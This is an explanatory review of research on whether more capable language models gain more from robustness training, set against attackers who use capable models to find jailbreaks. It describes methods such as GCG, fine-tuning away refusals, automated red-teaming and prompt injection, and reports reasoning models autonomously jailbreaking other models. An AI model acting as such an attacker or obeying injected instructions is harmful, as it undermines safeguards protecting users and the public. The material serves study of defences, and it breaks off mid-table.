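# Who benefits if more capable AI models gain more from robustness training: developers or attackers?

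## What would it mean for one side to benefit from a more capable model's robustness?

Robustness training teaches an AI model to keep to its intended behaviour when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer first sets the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, then adjusts them so that the model follows instructions and declines certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets the model to help anyway, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in a domain.

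Attackers have more to gain from more capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report. But capability may also make a model easier to protect. If the same training makes a strong model much more robust and a weak one only slightly more, developers would seem to gain an advantage from AI progress without extra effort. However, attackers can use capable models to search for jailbreaks, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. So even if more capable models gain more from robustness training, developers may not be the ones who benefit.

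### Safeguards, and who controls them

The simplest robustness training is refusal training, in which the model learns from examples or human ratings to turn down harmful requests. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data, trains the model again, and repeats the process on the new version. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this loop in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In each round, they optimised 200 new attacked examples against the current model and added them to a growing pool. They then drew 1,000 training examples, some from that pool and some from ordinary data. Each round needs new attacks because the old ones stop working as the model learns. The developer's own search also limits the result, because an attack the developer hasn't found adds no examples to the pool.

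Training is the first of several layers of defence. Bengio and colleagues describe a defence-in-depth strategy that backs up the trained model with filters on requests and answers, then monitoring after release, and finally society's general ability to absorb harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds banning malicious users and fixing known jailbreaks. "Safeguards" covers all these technical measures. A model can therefore look robust in a test because it has learned to refuse, or because a separate monitoring model caught the answer before it reached the user.

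Which layers of defense survive depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, so it can monitor use, fix weaknesses and ban users. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its users can switch off any filter, and they can fine-tune the model (train it further on a comparatively small dataset), which can undo its refusals with little effort. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo them this way.

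### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers usually measure robustness by its opposite, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because most published rates count attack goals achieved rather than individual successful attacks. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests fifty times and counts a request as a success for the attacker when any try works, the rate can be far higher than the share of tries that worked.

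If each try succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker with a budget of K tries has a 1 − (1 − p)^K chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

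A person or program must also judge whether an answer counts as harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack method at 96% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six such judges and concludes that their differing definitions make results hard to compare across studies. Using the same judge throughout doesn't fully solve this. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. Comparisons between large and small models are open to this error because the models write differently.

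### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Write robustness as R(C, T), where C is the model's capability and T the amount of robustness training, and take a less capable model C₁ and a more capable model C₂. Three quantities matter:

- The effect of capability alone is R(C₂, 0) − R(C₁, 0), the difference between the two models before either has any robustness training.
- The effect of training alone is R(C₁, T) − R(C₁, 0), the improvement that training brings at a fixed level of capability.
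- Their interaction is the robustness gain from capability, the extra robustness that the same training yields in the more capable model:

[R(C₂, T) − R(C₂, 0)] − [R(C₁, T) − R(C₁, 0)]

If the interaction is zero, training makes both models more robust by the same amount. The more capable model may still be more robust, but by the same margin as before training.

A survey of released products cannot separate these quantities. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relation, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. But the companies had put very different amounts of work into their defences, so C and T varied together. To measure the interaction, a researcher has to control the training and decide what "the same training" means. A round of training takes more computation on a large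 model than on a small one, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach a given robustness.

The choice of scale is an even bigger problem. In a hypothetical example, training cuts the success rate of a single attack attempt from 90% to 20% in a small model, and from 60% to 3% in a large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
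| Success per try, before and after training | 90% → 20% | 60% → 3% |
| Fall in percentage points | 70 | 57 |
| Fall in log-odds | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Average tries until the first success | 1.1 → 5 | 1.7 → 33 |
| Success within ten tries | about 100% → 89% | about 100% → 26% |

The small model gains more in percentage points, but the large model gains more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The formula gives −13 in percentage points and about +0.3 in log-odds, and both answers are correct. The large model started at 60%, so it had fewer percentage points to lose, but log-odds have no lower limit, so a drop from rare to very rare can still count as a large change. Changing the budget can also reverse the sign without a change of units. Over ten independent tries, shown in the last row, the small model's rate falls by only 11 points and the large model's by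 74.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol apply the same formula to lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects and smaller than their product. They also note that if two factors each affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, so readers learn very little from being told only that an interaction exists. They recommend choosing the scale to suit the purpose. For example, if there are a hundred doses of a drug and two groups of patients, the difference between cure rates with and without the drug shows which group would have more cures from those doses, while the ratio can favor the wrong group.

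How to measure a gain in robustness depends on the attacker. If a fixed number of attacks will each be tried once, the percentage-point drop in the attack success rate shows how many breaches training prevents. If an attacker can keep trying, the number of tries needed to succeed matters instead, and by that measure the large model in the example has gained far more. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which this simple arithmetic leaves out.

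### What each side needs in order to profit

A developer benefits from a more capable model's extra robustness by controlling the training and making users go through the trained model. With a closed model, the developer can do both as long as the weights stay secret. With an open-weight model, the developer controls the training only until release, after which users can remove the defences.

Unlike a developer, an attacker gains nothing directly from a target's robustness. The attacker benefits from the capability that comes with it, in a model they can access and use freely. Both developers and attackers can use AI models to search for attacks, a practice called automated red-teaming, which developers do before release and attackers do after it. The relevant measure for the attacker is then the capability gap, which is the attacking model's capability minus the target's, as measured on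 a benchmark. A well-defended closed model may refuse to help with such a search, in which case its robustness protects other models as well as itself. Attackers can avoid these refusals by using an open-weight model that has had them removed.

One side can also benefit by gaining time. The UK AI Security Institute expects that the cost of building a model with any given capability will keep falling, and that poorly defended models as capable as today's best will therefore appear eventually. Strong safeguards on the leading systems still create what it calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability appears in well-defended systems and when malicious users can get it cheaply. Even a developer that always loses to attackers in the long run could give society some months to prepare.

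### When both sides spend more

Capability growth strengthens both attackers and defenders, so a finding about defence alone cannot show who benefits. Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes as both sides invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and use it to measure the balance in two ways. The first is to fix a level of success and divide the defender's investment by the least the attacker must invest to reach it. If an attacker needs $10,000 to defeat a $1 million defence, the ratio is 100, and a higher ratio means attack is easier. The second is to fix the ratio of the two investments and see how well the attacker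 does.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws shows why the side that benefits can change as both put in more effort. A system has N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, each up to N, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws at one unit each, 2.5 at five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but it helps the defender once the defender has found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

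They list four conditions that together suffice for it: fully covering a weak point stops attacks there; the defender can eventually cover every weak point; at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find thinly covered places; and the overall attack succeeds if there is at least one real opening and fails if there are none. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way before they can form a complete barrier. In that case, more missiles on both sides favour the attacker.

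Jailbreaks clearly meet the last two conditions, but it is doubtful that they meet the other two. Training against a known attack may only make it rarer, and nobody can enumerate every possible input to a language model, though a model that generalises well from each attack it trains on might still cover much of the range. The robustness gain from capability would enter here, by changing the function F so that each unit of defensive effort achieved more. A better attacking model acts through A. The flaw model also assumes a single round in which no new flaws appear, whereas developers release new models every few months. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and this overlap seems likely if both search with similar models.

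For developers to benefit more than attackers, the evidence would have to show that the gain matters against an attacker who can try again, and that it extends to attacks that were absent from training. It would also have to show that, as both sides spend more, the cost of a successful attack rises faster than the cost of preventing it, and that the safeguards stay in place once the model is in use.

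Attackers would come out ahead if a more capable model improved the search for jailbreaks more than it improved the target's resistance. They would also benefit if they could get such a model, free of refusals, soon after the best-defended systems appear. Attackers who want the capability itself would benefit if they could get it from an open-weight model without a jailbreak.

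## Do more capable models gain more from robustness training, and does the gain outrun the attacker?

Larger language models learn to resist an attack from fewer examples than smaller ones need, but they don't clearly gain more from the training in the sense defined above. In the main study of the question, Howe and colleagues ran their adversarial training loop on models of many sizes and then measured how much computation an attacker needed to break them. At every size, an attacker who doubled their computation whenever the developer did would have had the advantage. That advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think developers could still win in the long run.

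### How the experiment worked

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models. Pythia is a set of research models trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens (short fragments of text), so differences between large and small ones come from size and chance, not from the data. The Pythia models they used ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a much more capable family. They attacked versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but adversarially trained them only up to 7 billion. Parameter count is a rough stand-in for capability, and on the easier tasks it made little difference to ordinary performance. In telling spam from other email, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest was 99% accurate.

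In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two answers: whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, which of two words is longer, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and which of two is more harmless. In the seventh, StrongREJECT, chat versions of Qwen2.5 receive harmful questions and another language model judges whether they answered. The two-answer tasks need no judge, because an attack succeeds when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. They also suit very small models, whereas on StrongREJECT only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the harmful questions before any attack.

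All three attacks in the study add text to the input. RandomToken and BEAST need only the model's outputs, but GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the model's weights. GCG is the strongest, and Howe and colleagues used it for most of their adversarial training and testing. Only the developer can run GCG directly on a closed model, so many of the results describe an attacker with more access than ordinary users of commercial chatbots have.

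### Size without robustness training

Howe and colleagues first attacked models that had learned their task but had no robustness training. On the film review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the task of comparing word lengths, model size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

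Part of the reason is chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, found that random variation between training runs could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a similar lack of pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. Of three sizes with no known adversarial training, the middle one (3 billion parameters) was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better the larger the model was.

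StrongREJECT was the exception, with larger chat models resisting GCG better at every step up in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had already given the chat models safety training, which larger models learn from more readily. That would support the idea that capability makes robustness training more effective. But the experiment didn't include versions of the same models without safety training, so it can't show how much of the difference existed before that training.

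### Fewer examples, more computation

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the GCG attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

Howe and colleagues call larger models more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, because these models needed fewer rounds but more arithmetic operations in total.

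Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this trade-off by reanalysing the experiment's public data under a plan he registered before looking at the results. He used eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and asked how much training each needed to bring GCG's success rate on the spam task down to 10%. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42 and the compute rose as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so by these estimates it needed about one-twelfth as many examples but about 33 times as much compute.

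Whether this helps developers depends on what they are short of. A developer whose attack examples come from human experts should care most about the number of examples needed, and Howe and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger models have a profound advantage there. Compute may not be much of an obstacle either. The compute needed to reach the 10% target grew as N^0.60, while the compute for a Pythia model's original training grows in proportion to N. Reaching the target therefore took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model, but only about 0.03% for the largest. Two of the other three tasks also gave exponents clearly below 1, while the result for word lengths was too uncertain to classify.

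### A head start is not a bigger gain

A model can need fewer examples to reach a fixed target without gaining more from each one. Suppose a small model starts with an attack success rate of 90% and a large one with 60%, and each round of training lowers the log-odds of success by 1 in both. The small model needs six rounds to get below 5% and the large model needs four. The large model is more sample-efficient, but each round had the same effect on both, so the robustness gain from capability is zero in log-odds by the formula in the previous section.

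This is close to what Howe and colleagues found. In their experiments, large and small models improved at similar rates, whatever their starting point. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not increase it. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that more capable models gain more from robustness training.

A constant advantage can still help a developer a lot if attackers can keep trying. After four rounds in the example, an attacker would need about 7 tries on average against the small model and 37 against the large one, even though both models gained the same amount in log-odds.

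A head start alone would have to be large to explain the twelvefold difference in examples that Canale estimated. If the attack success rate starts at 90% for a small model and both models improve at the same rate, it would have to start at about 14% for the large model to reach the 10% target with a twelfth of the examples. Such a gap may be realistic, since Gleave (2024) said in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the project, that the success rate on spam before adversarial training ranged from around 90% to around 10% across the model sizes.

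Another possible explanation is that the training differed somewhat across model sizes. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds and the largest only 5. They also lengthened the training attack eightfold from the first round to the last, so the small models spent many rounds on weak attacks while the large ones moved quickly to strong ones. Canale points out that this probably overstates the compute needed to train the small models. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but Canale's estimate of the compute exponent for them is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

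### Attacks that were not in the training

A developer can't know which attacks a model will face, so a robustness gain is worth much more if it carries over to new ones. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG protected models of every size against a longer run of GCG and against BEAST, a weaker attack. The models' resistance to BEAST rose in proportion to their resistance to GCG, so size brought no extra benefit when the attack switched from GCG to BEAST.

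The models had trained on attacks at the very end of the input. When the testers moved the attack text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the testers moved the text to the beginning, no model of any size resisted it reliably. They ran this last test only once because it was expensive, but it suggests that the benefit of size disappears quickly as attacks become less familiar.

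The pattern reversed when models were trained on a weak attack, RandomToken, and tested on a strong one, GCG. Small models' failure rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. In 2024, Howe and colleagues had reported that only the larger models benefited from this kind of training, and suggested that those models were learning a more abstract idea of defence. The later paper, with more models and more runs, suggests instead that simple methods are enough to lower a small model's failure rate from almost 100%, while a large model that already fails less often needs harder examples to improve.

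The choice of training attack could matter more than the size of the model. Canale looked at Pythia models whose robustness training used only the RandomToken attack, and the GCG attack's success rate against them never fell to 10% at any point in training. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

### When attacker and developer both double their compute

To find out who gains as both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues also varied the length of the attacks. Longer attacks succeeded more often, and the improvement was smooth for models of every size, both before and after adversarial training. If p is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

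log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log κ + b

When success is rare, p grows roughly in proportion to κ^a. Doubling the compute then doubles the success rate if a is 1, and raises it by about 40% if a is 0.5. The value of a was often lower for larger models, so extra compute raised the attacker's success rate by a smaller factor, although this was not true for every task and attack.

They then fixed the attack success rate at 2% and asked how much compute A the attacker would need after the developer had spent D on adversarial training. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the results for each model lie near a straight line, which means that

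A = k · D^s

where k sets the height of the line and s is its slope. With a slope of 1, an attacker must double spending whenever the developer does. Every slope they found was below 1, which means that the attacker can spend less than that and still succeed 2% of the time. The slopes were lower still when the attack differed from the one in training.

Take a slope of 0.6, which is an illustration and not an estimate from the study. Each time the developer doubles D, the attacker needs 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much compute as before. An attacker who doubles spending too has more than enough, and the surplus grows with each doubling:

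| Times both sides double | Growth in each side's compute | Growth in compute the attacker needs | Attacker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 32× | 8× | 4× |
| 10 | 1,024× | 64× | 16× |

The attacker can use that surplus to push the success rate above 2%.

A slope shows how compute requirements grow, but it doesn't show which side uses more at a given moment. In his talk, Gleave said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than an attack. That ratio overstates the developer's disadvantage, because the developer uses D once to protect the model against everyone, whereas an attacker uses A on a single input for a 2% chance of success. If D were 10,000 times A, attackers as a group would match the developer's compute after 10,000 attacks, about 200 of which would succeed. This comparison assumes that attackers start afresh for each input, as the GCG attacks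 in the study did. A universal jailbreak would let them spread their compute over many inputs too.

### Could larger models reverse the result?

Howe and colleagues argue that the slope for any one model matters less in the long run than how the line shifts as developers move to larger models. In their results, the lines for larger models sit higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more compute against the same amount of defence. A developer who keeps moving to larger models and adversarially training them therefore moves from one line to the next instead of following a single line with a slope below 1. If the lines keep shifting in the same direction, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

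Some of this shift happens only because large models cost more to run. To see how much, suppose that the compute for one round of training and the compute for one step of an attack are both proportional to model size N. Ignoring constants, r rounds of training cost D = N · r. Suppose also that the number of steps an attack needs is h · r^s, where h is the difficulty of attacking a model of a given size. The attacker's compute is then

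A = N · h · (D/N)^s = h · N^(1−s) · D^s

Comparing this with the earlier formula gives k = h · N^(1−s), which rises with N even when h stays the same. That rise doesn't give the developer a greater advantage over the attacker, because making the model ten times larger and training it for the same number of rounds raises both D and A tenfold. The developer's advantage grows only if h also rises with model size, so that attacks on larger models take more steps after the same amount of training.

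There is some evidence that h rises. Howe and colleagues found that after a small amount of adversarial training, larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models were harder to attack than smaller ones. This held even when they measured attack compute as a fraction of each model's original training compute, which largely cancels out the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models needed more attack steps than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

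The compute needed to run the model also accounts for much of the difference in another study. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured the average compute needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. For GCG, it rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters, and GCG spends almost all of its compute running the model it attacks, so most of the increase would have happened even if the number of steps had stayed the same. For a low-compute attack that uses ready-made templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker who can choose between the two would have little reason to use GCG, so the larger model's apparent advantage would mostly disappear.

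The prediction that defence will eventually win also extrapolates well beyond the data. The largest Pythia model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, and attackers had the advantage throughout that range. Howe and colleagues don't estimate the model size at which this advantage would end. The largest model, which matters most for the trend, had only five rounds of adversarial training. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than any in the study.

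Gleave, a co-author of the study, was more pessimistic in his 2024 talk. He said that the balance strongly favoured attackers and didn't seem to change much with size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. If a successful attack on a model ten times larger is worth ten times as much to the attacker, a tenfold rise in A is no deterrent. The earlier results he presented looked slightly better for developers in one respect. He described a slope of about 1, meaning that twice the adversarial training forced attackers to spend twice as much, whereas the slopes in the final paper are lower.

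A better defence could change the result too. Howe and colleagues used a simple form of adversarial training, and they note that GCG finds training examples less efficiently than methods that work on the model's internal activity instead of its input. They also left out the filters and monitoring that commercial developers add. Either more efficient training or these added protections could raise the slope or the height of the line, so the experiment shows only that attackers win against this particular defence at these model sizes.

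### What happened in computer vision

Computer vision researchers had already studied whether scale would solve robustness. Their standard test lets an attacker slightly change every pixel of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 image classifiers and found that the best accuracy under attack grew only as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, a hundred times more compute would raise accuracy from 60% to about 63%. They acknowledge using one small dataset and having no confidence intervals. Their accuracy also fell more than three points short of a published result they tried to reproduce, so their exact exponent deserves little weight.

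Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that some of the poor return came from wasted compute, because earlier researchers had trained models that were too large for the amount of data. By balancing the two better, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack, three percentage points above the previous record. They then fitted a formula in which errors shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but never fall below a fixed minimum. It predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

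The 90% limit was partly due to a fault in the test. People often couldn't identify the object in the images that had fooled the best model, because the attack had blurred it or made it look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of those 2,629 images invalid for this reason, and estimated that human accuracy on the whole test would also be about 90%.

Both studies suggest that larger models benefit from adversarial training but that scale alone is an inefficient way to become robust. It's hard to say how far this carries over to language. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request rather than make only tiny changes, which should make defence harder. But a language model can also take into account what a request is for, and a classifier of small photographs has nothing comparable to use. Both studies also held the attack fixed, so they don't show what would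 happen if attackers scaled up too.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a more recent study of vision models, found a steadier benefit from size. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and models of similar size performed similarly despite different training methods. But that average includes results on random disturbances and ordinary image corruption, and a model that copes with those may still fail when someone deliberately searches for its weaknesses.

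### Evidence from newer language models

Newer studies of language models have produced conflicting results on whether larger models benefit more from robustness training. The clearest evidence that they do comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which tested two training methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other was a version of DPO that introduces the training in stages. The attack success rate was 5 percentage points lower with the staged version than with standard DPO on the smallest model, and 26 to 27 points lower on the two larger ones.

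The gap between the two methods widened with model size because standard DPO did worse on the larger models. Attacks on models trained with the staged method worked 8% to 12% of the time at every size, so that method didn't make larger models more robust than small ones. The result shows that a good training method can matter more as models grow, which is useful to a developer who has one. It doesn't show that the same training works better on a more capable model. It also rests on only one training run at each size.

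*StepSafe* (2026) comes closer to the comparison this question needs. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on when to intervene for safety, using the same data and settings for both, and reports how each model did without the training. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 27.6% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to 21.7% for the larger one. The smaller model gained more whether the gain is measured in percentage points, log-odds or the average number of tries an attacker would need. Two model sizes are only weak evidence of a general trend, but the result agrees with the finding that larger models may start ahead without gaining more.

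The narrower claim that larger models need fewer examples has better support. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) covers models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those given safety training only after general training, the ability to recognise unsafe content improved rapidly with size, possibly because larger models can learn more from limited safety data. However, recognising unsafe content is easier than resisting someone trying to disguise it.

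More capable models may also help developers by producing better attacks to train against. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacking model and a defending model improve by playing against each other. The resulting defenders were substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. In a similar experiment, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a defender with 7 billion parameters became more robust when trained against an opponent with 14 billion parameters than against one with 7 billion. If this holds more widely, a developer could use its most capable model to strengthen the others, even if that model gains no more than they do from the same training.

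Capable models may also be able to resist attacks by doing more computation before they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that handle both images and text, most of them small. Extra computation could make them much more robust if their training had already equipped them to apply safety rules to unfamiliar attacks. The benefit of robustness training would then depend on the computation a model does after training, which the experiments with classifiers could not show.

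Google DeepMind adversarially trained Gemini, a leading commercial model, against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. Many researchers had expected adversarial training to damage a general-purpose model. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they followed the attacker's instructions better too. The team doesn't consider adversarial training sufficient on its own, since nobody can list every possible attack.

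The Gemini work shows that adversarial training can help at the scale where the question matters most, but it doesn't compare the gain across model sizes. *StepSafe* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* do, but only up to 8 billion parameters. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured are also limited, because all of their attacks are fixed search procedures that improve only by running for longer. A capable language model could help an attacker find a better method, and the attacker would then need fewer resources to attack the same model.

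## How much does a more capable model strengthen the attacker?

A better attacking model can multiply the success rate against an unchanged target, and it helps most when the target is hard to break. The main evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025), in which language models tried to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If that pattern holds, an attacker who never improves will find each new generation of models harder to break, while existing models will become easier to break as better attackers appear.

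### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues tested 29 targets with attacks that imitate human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The attacking model writes a message, reads the target's answer and tries again.

They removed the attackers' own refusals before the tests, because a model that declines to write jailbreaks looks like a weak attacker even if it could write good ones. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) simulated more than 6,000 conversations between attacking and target models and found a correlation of −0.93 between how often an attacker refused and how much harmful content it obtained.

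For capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. They then fitted a curve to the results for each target, and the typical curve was

logit(success) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), the same log-odds as before, and δ is the capability gap, logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

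Suppose a target scores 0.85 and its developer never changes it. An attacker that scores 0.62 has a gap of 0.490 − 1.735 = −1.245. The formula gives log-odds of −2.94, or a success rate of about 5%. The table shows what happens as the attacker improves.

| Attacker's score | Capability gap δ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.80 | −0.35 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 50% |

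The attacker that scores 0.80 is less capable than the target, but it succeeds four times as often as the one that scores 0.62. An attacker as capable as the target fails more often than it succeeds, and an attacker needs a score of about 0.90 to succeed half the time.

If extra robustness training lowered the formula's constant from −0.79 to −1.79, the success rate of the attacker scoring 0.80 would fall from 20% to about 8%. The attacker could cancel this improvement by moving to a model that scores 0.88, which would widen the gap by 1/1.73, or 0.58. If the developer does no further training, the added protection therefore lasts only until attackers can get a model that good.

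### What a benchmark score misses

Some targets were far from the typical curve. Meta's early Llama models, which had heavy safety training, were harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. This is good news for developers because a model can be robust without being especially capable. But safety training and capability both differ between targets, so if the developers of more capable models also trained them harder to refuse, some of the apparent effect of capability is due to that training.

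The formula uses only the difference in capability between attacker and target, so equal gains by both cancel out. This is a convenient summary of the data, but there is no deeper reason to expect the two effects to be equal in size. The estimated effect of attacker capability is probably more reliable than that of target capability. When two attackers are tested on the same target, they face the same safety training, so differences in that training can't explain why one does better.

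An attacker's success also correlated more strongly with its scores on social science questions than with its scores on STEM questions. Panfilov and colleagues link this to persuasion, and they recommend that developers measure how well their models can persuade and manipulate. This makes sense for attacks that rely on persuading the target. But a model that answers psychology exam questions well may not be good at manipulation, and a correlation across models can't show which ability makes the attacks succeed.

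Benchmark scores are harder to interpret near the top of the scale. Going from 0.95 to 0.97 changes the logit by about as much as going from 0.62 to 0.73, so a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could noticeably shift the predicted success rate. A model that has reached the ceiling can also keep improving as an attacker without its score changing.

Other experiments show the same general pattern with more scatter. Nathanson and colleagues used models from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.51 between the harm an attacker achieved and the logarithm of the ratio of its size to the target's, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Results also varied more between attackers than between targets, so the choice of attacker seems to have mattered more.

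Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) a set of 70 harmful requests and let them talk to nine target models without supervision. DeepSeek-R1 obtained answers with the highest harm grade on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B. The Qwen model often explained its tactics to the target, and sometimes dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A general benchmark is unlikely to predict these failures.

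Hagendorff and colleagues report a 97% success rate, but they count a request as broken if any of the four attackers got an answer with the worst grade from any of the nine targets. The rates for individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on a sample of the requests, only 4 of the targets' 900 answers received the worst grade. They conclude that reasoning is essential for this kind of attack. This is plausible, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker.

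### The same test on newer models

All of those models are now old. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran a similar comparison at Google DeepMind with models from this autumn. They studied prompt injection, which relies on hidden instructions, rather than jailbreaks. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The goals were mostly harmless, deliberately, so that a target that ignored such an instruction would do so because it came from the wrong place rather than because the target recognised something dangerous.

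The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 tries.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
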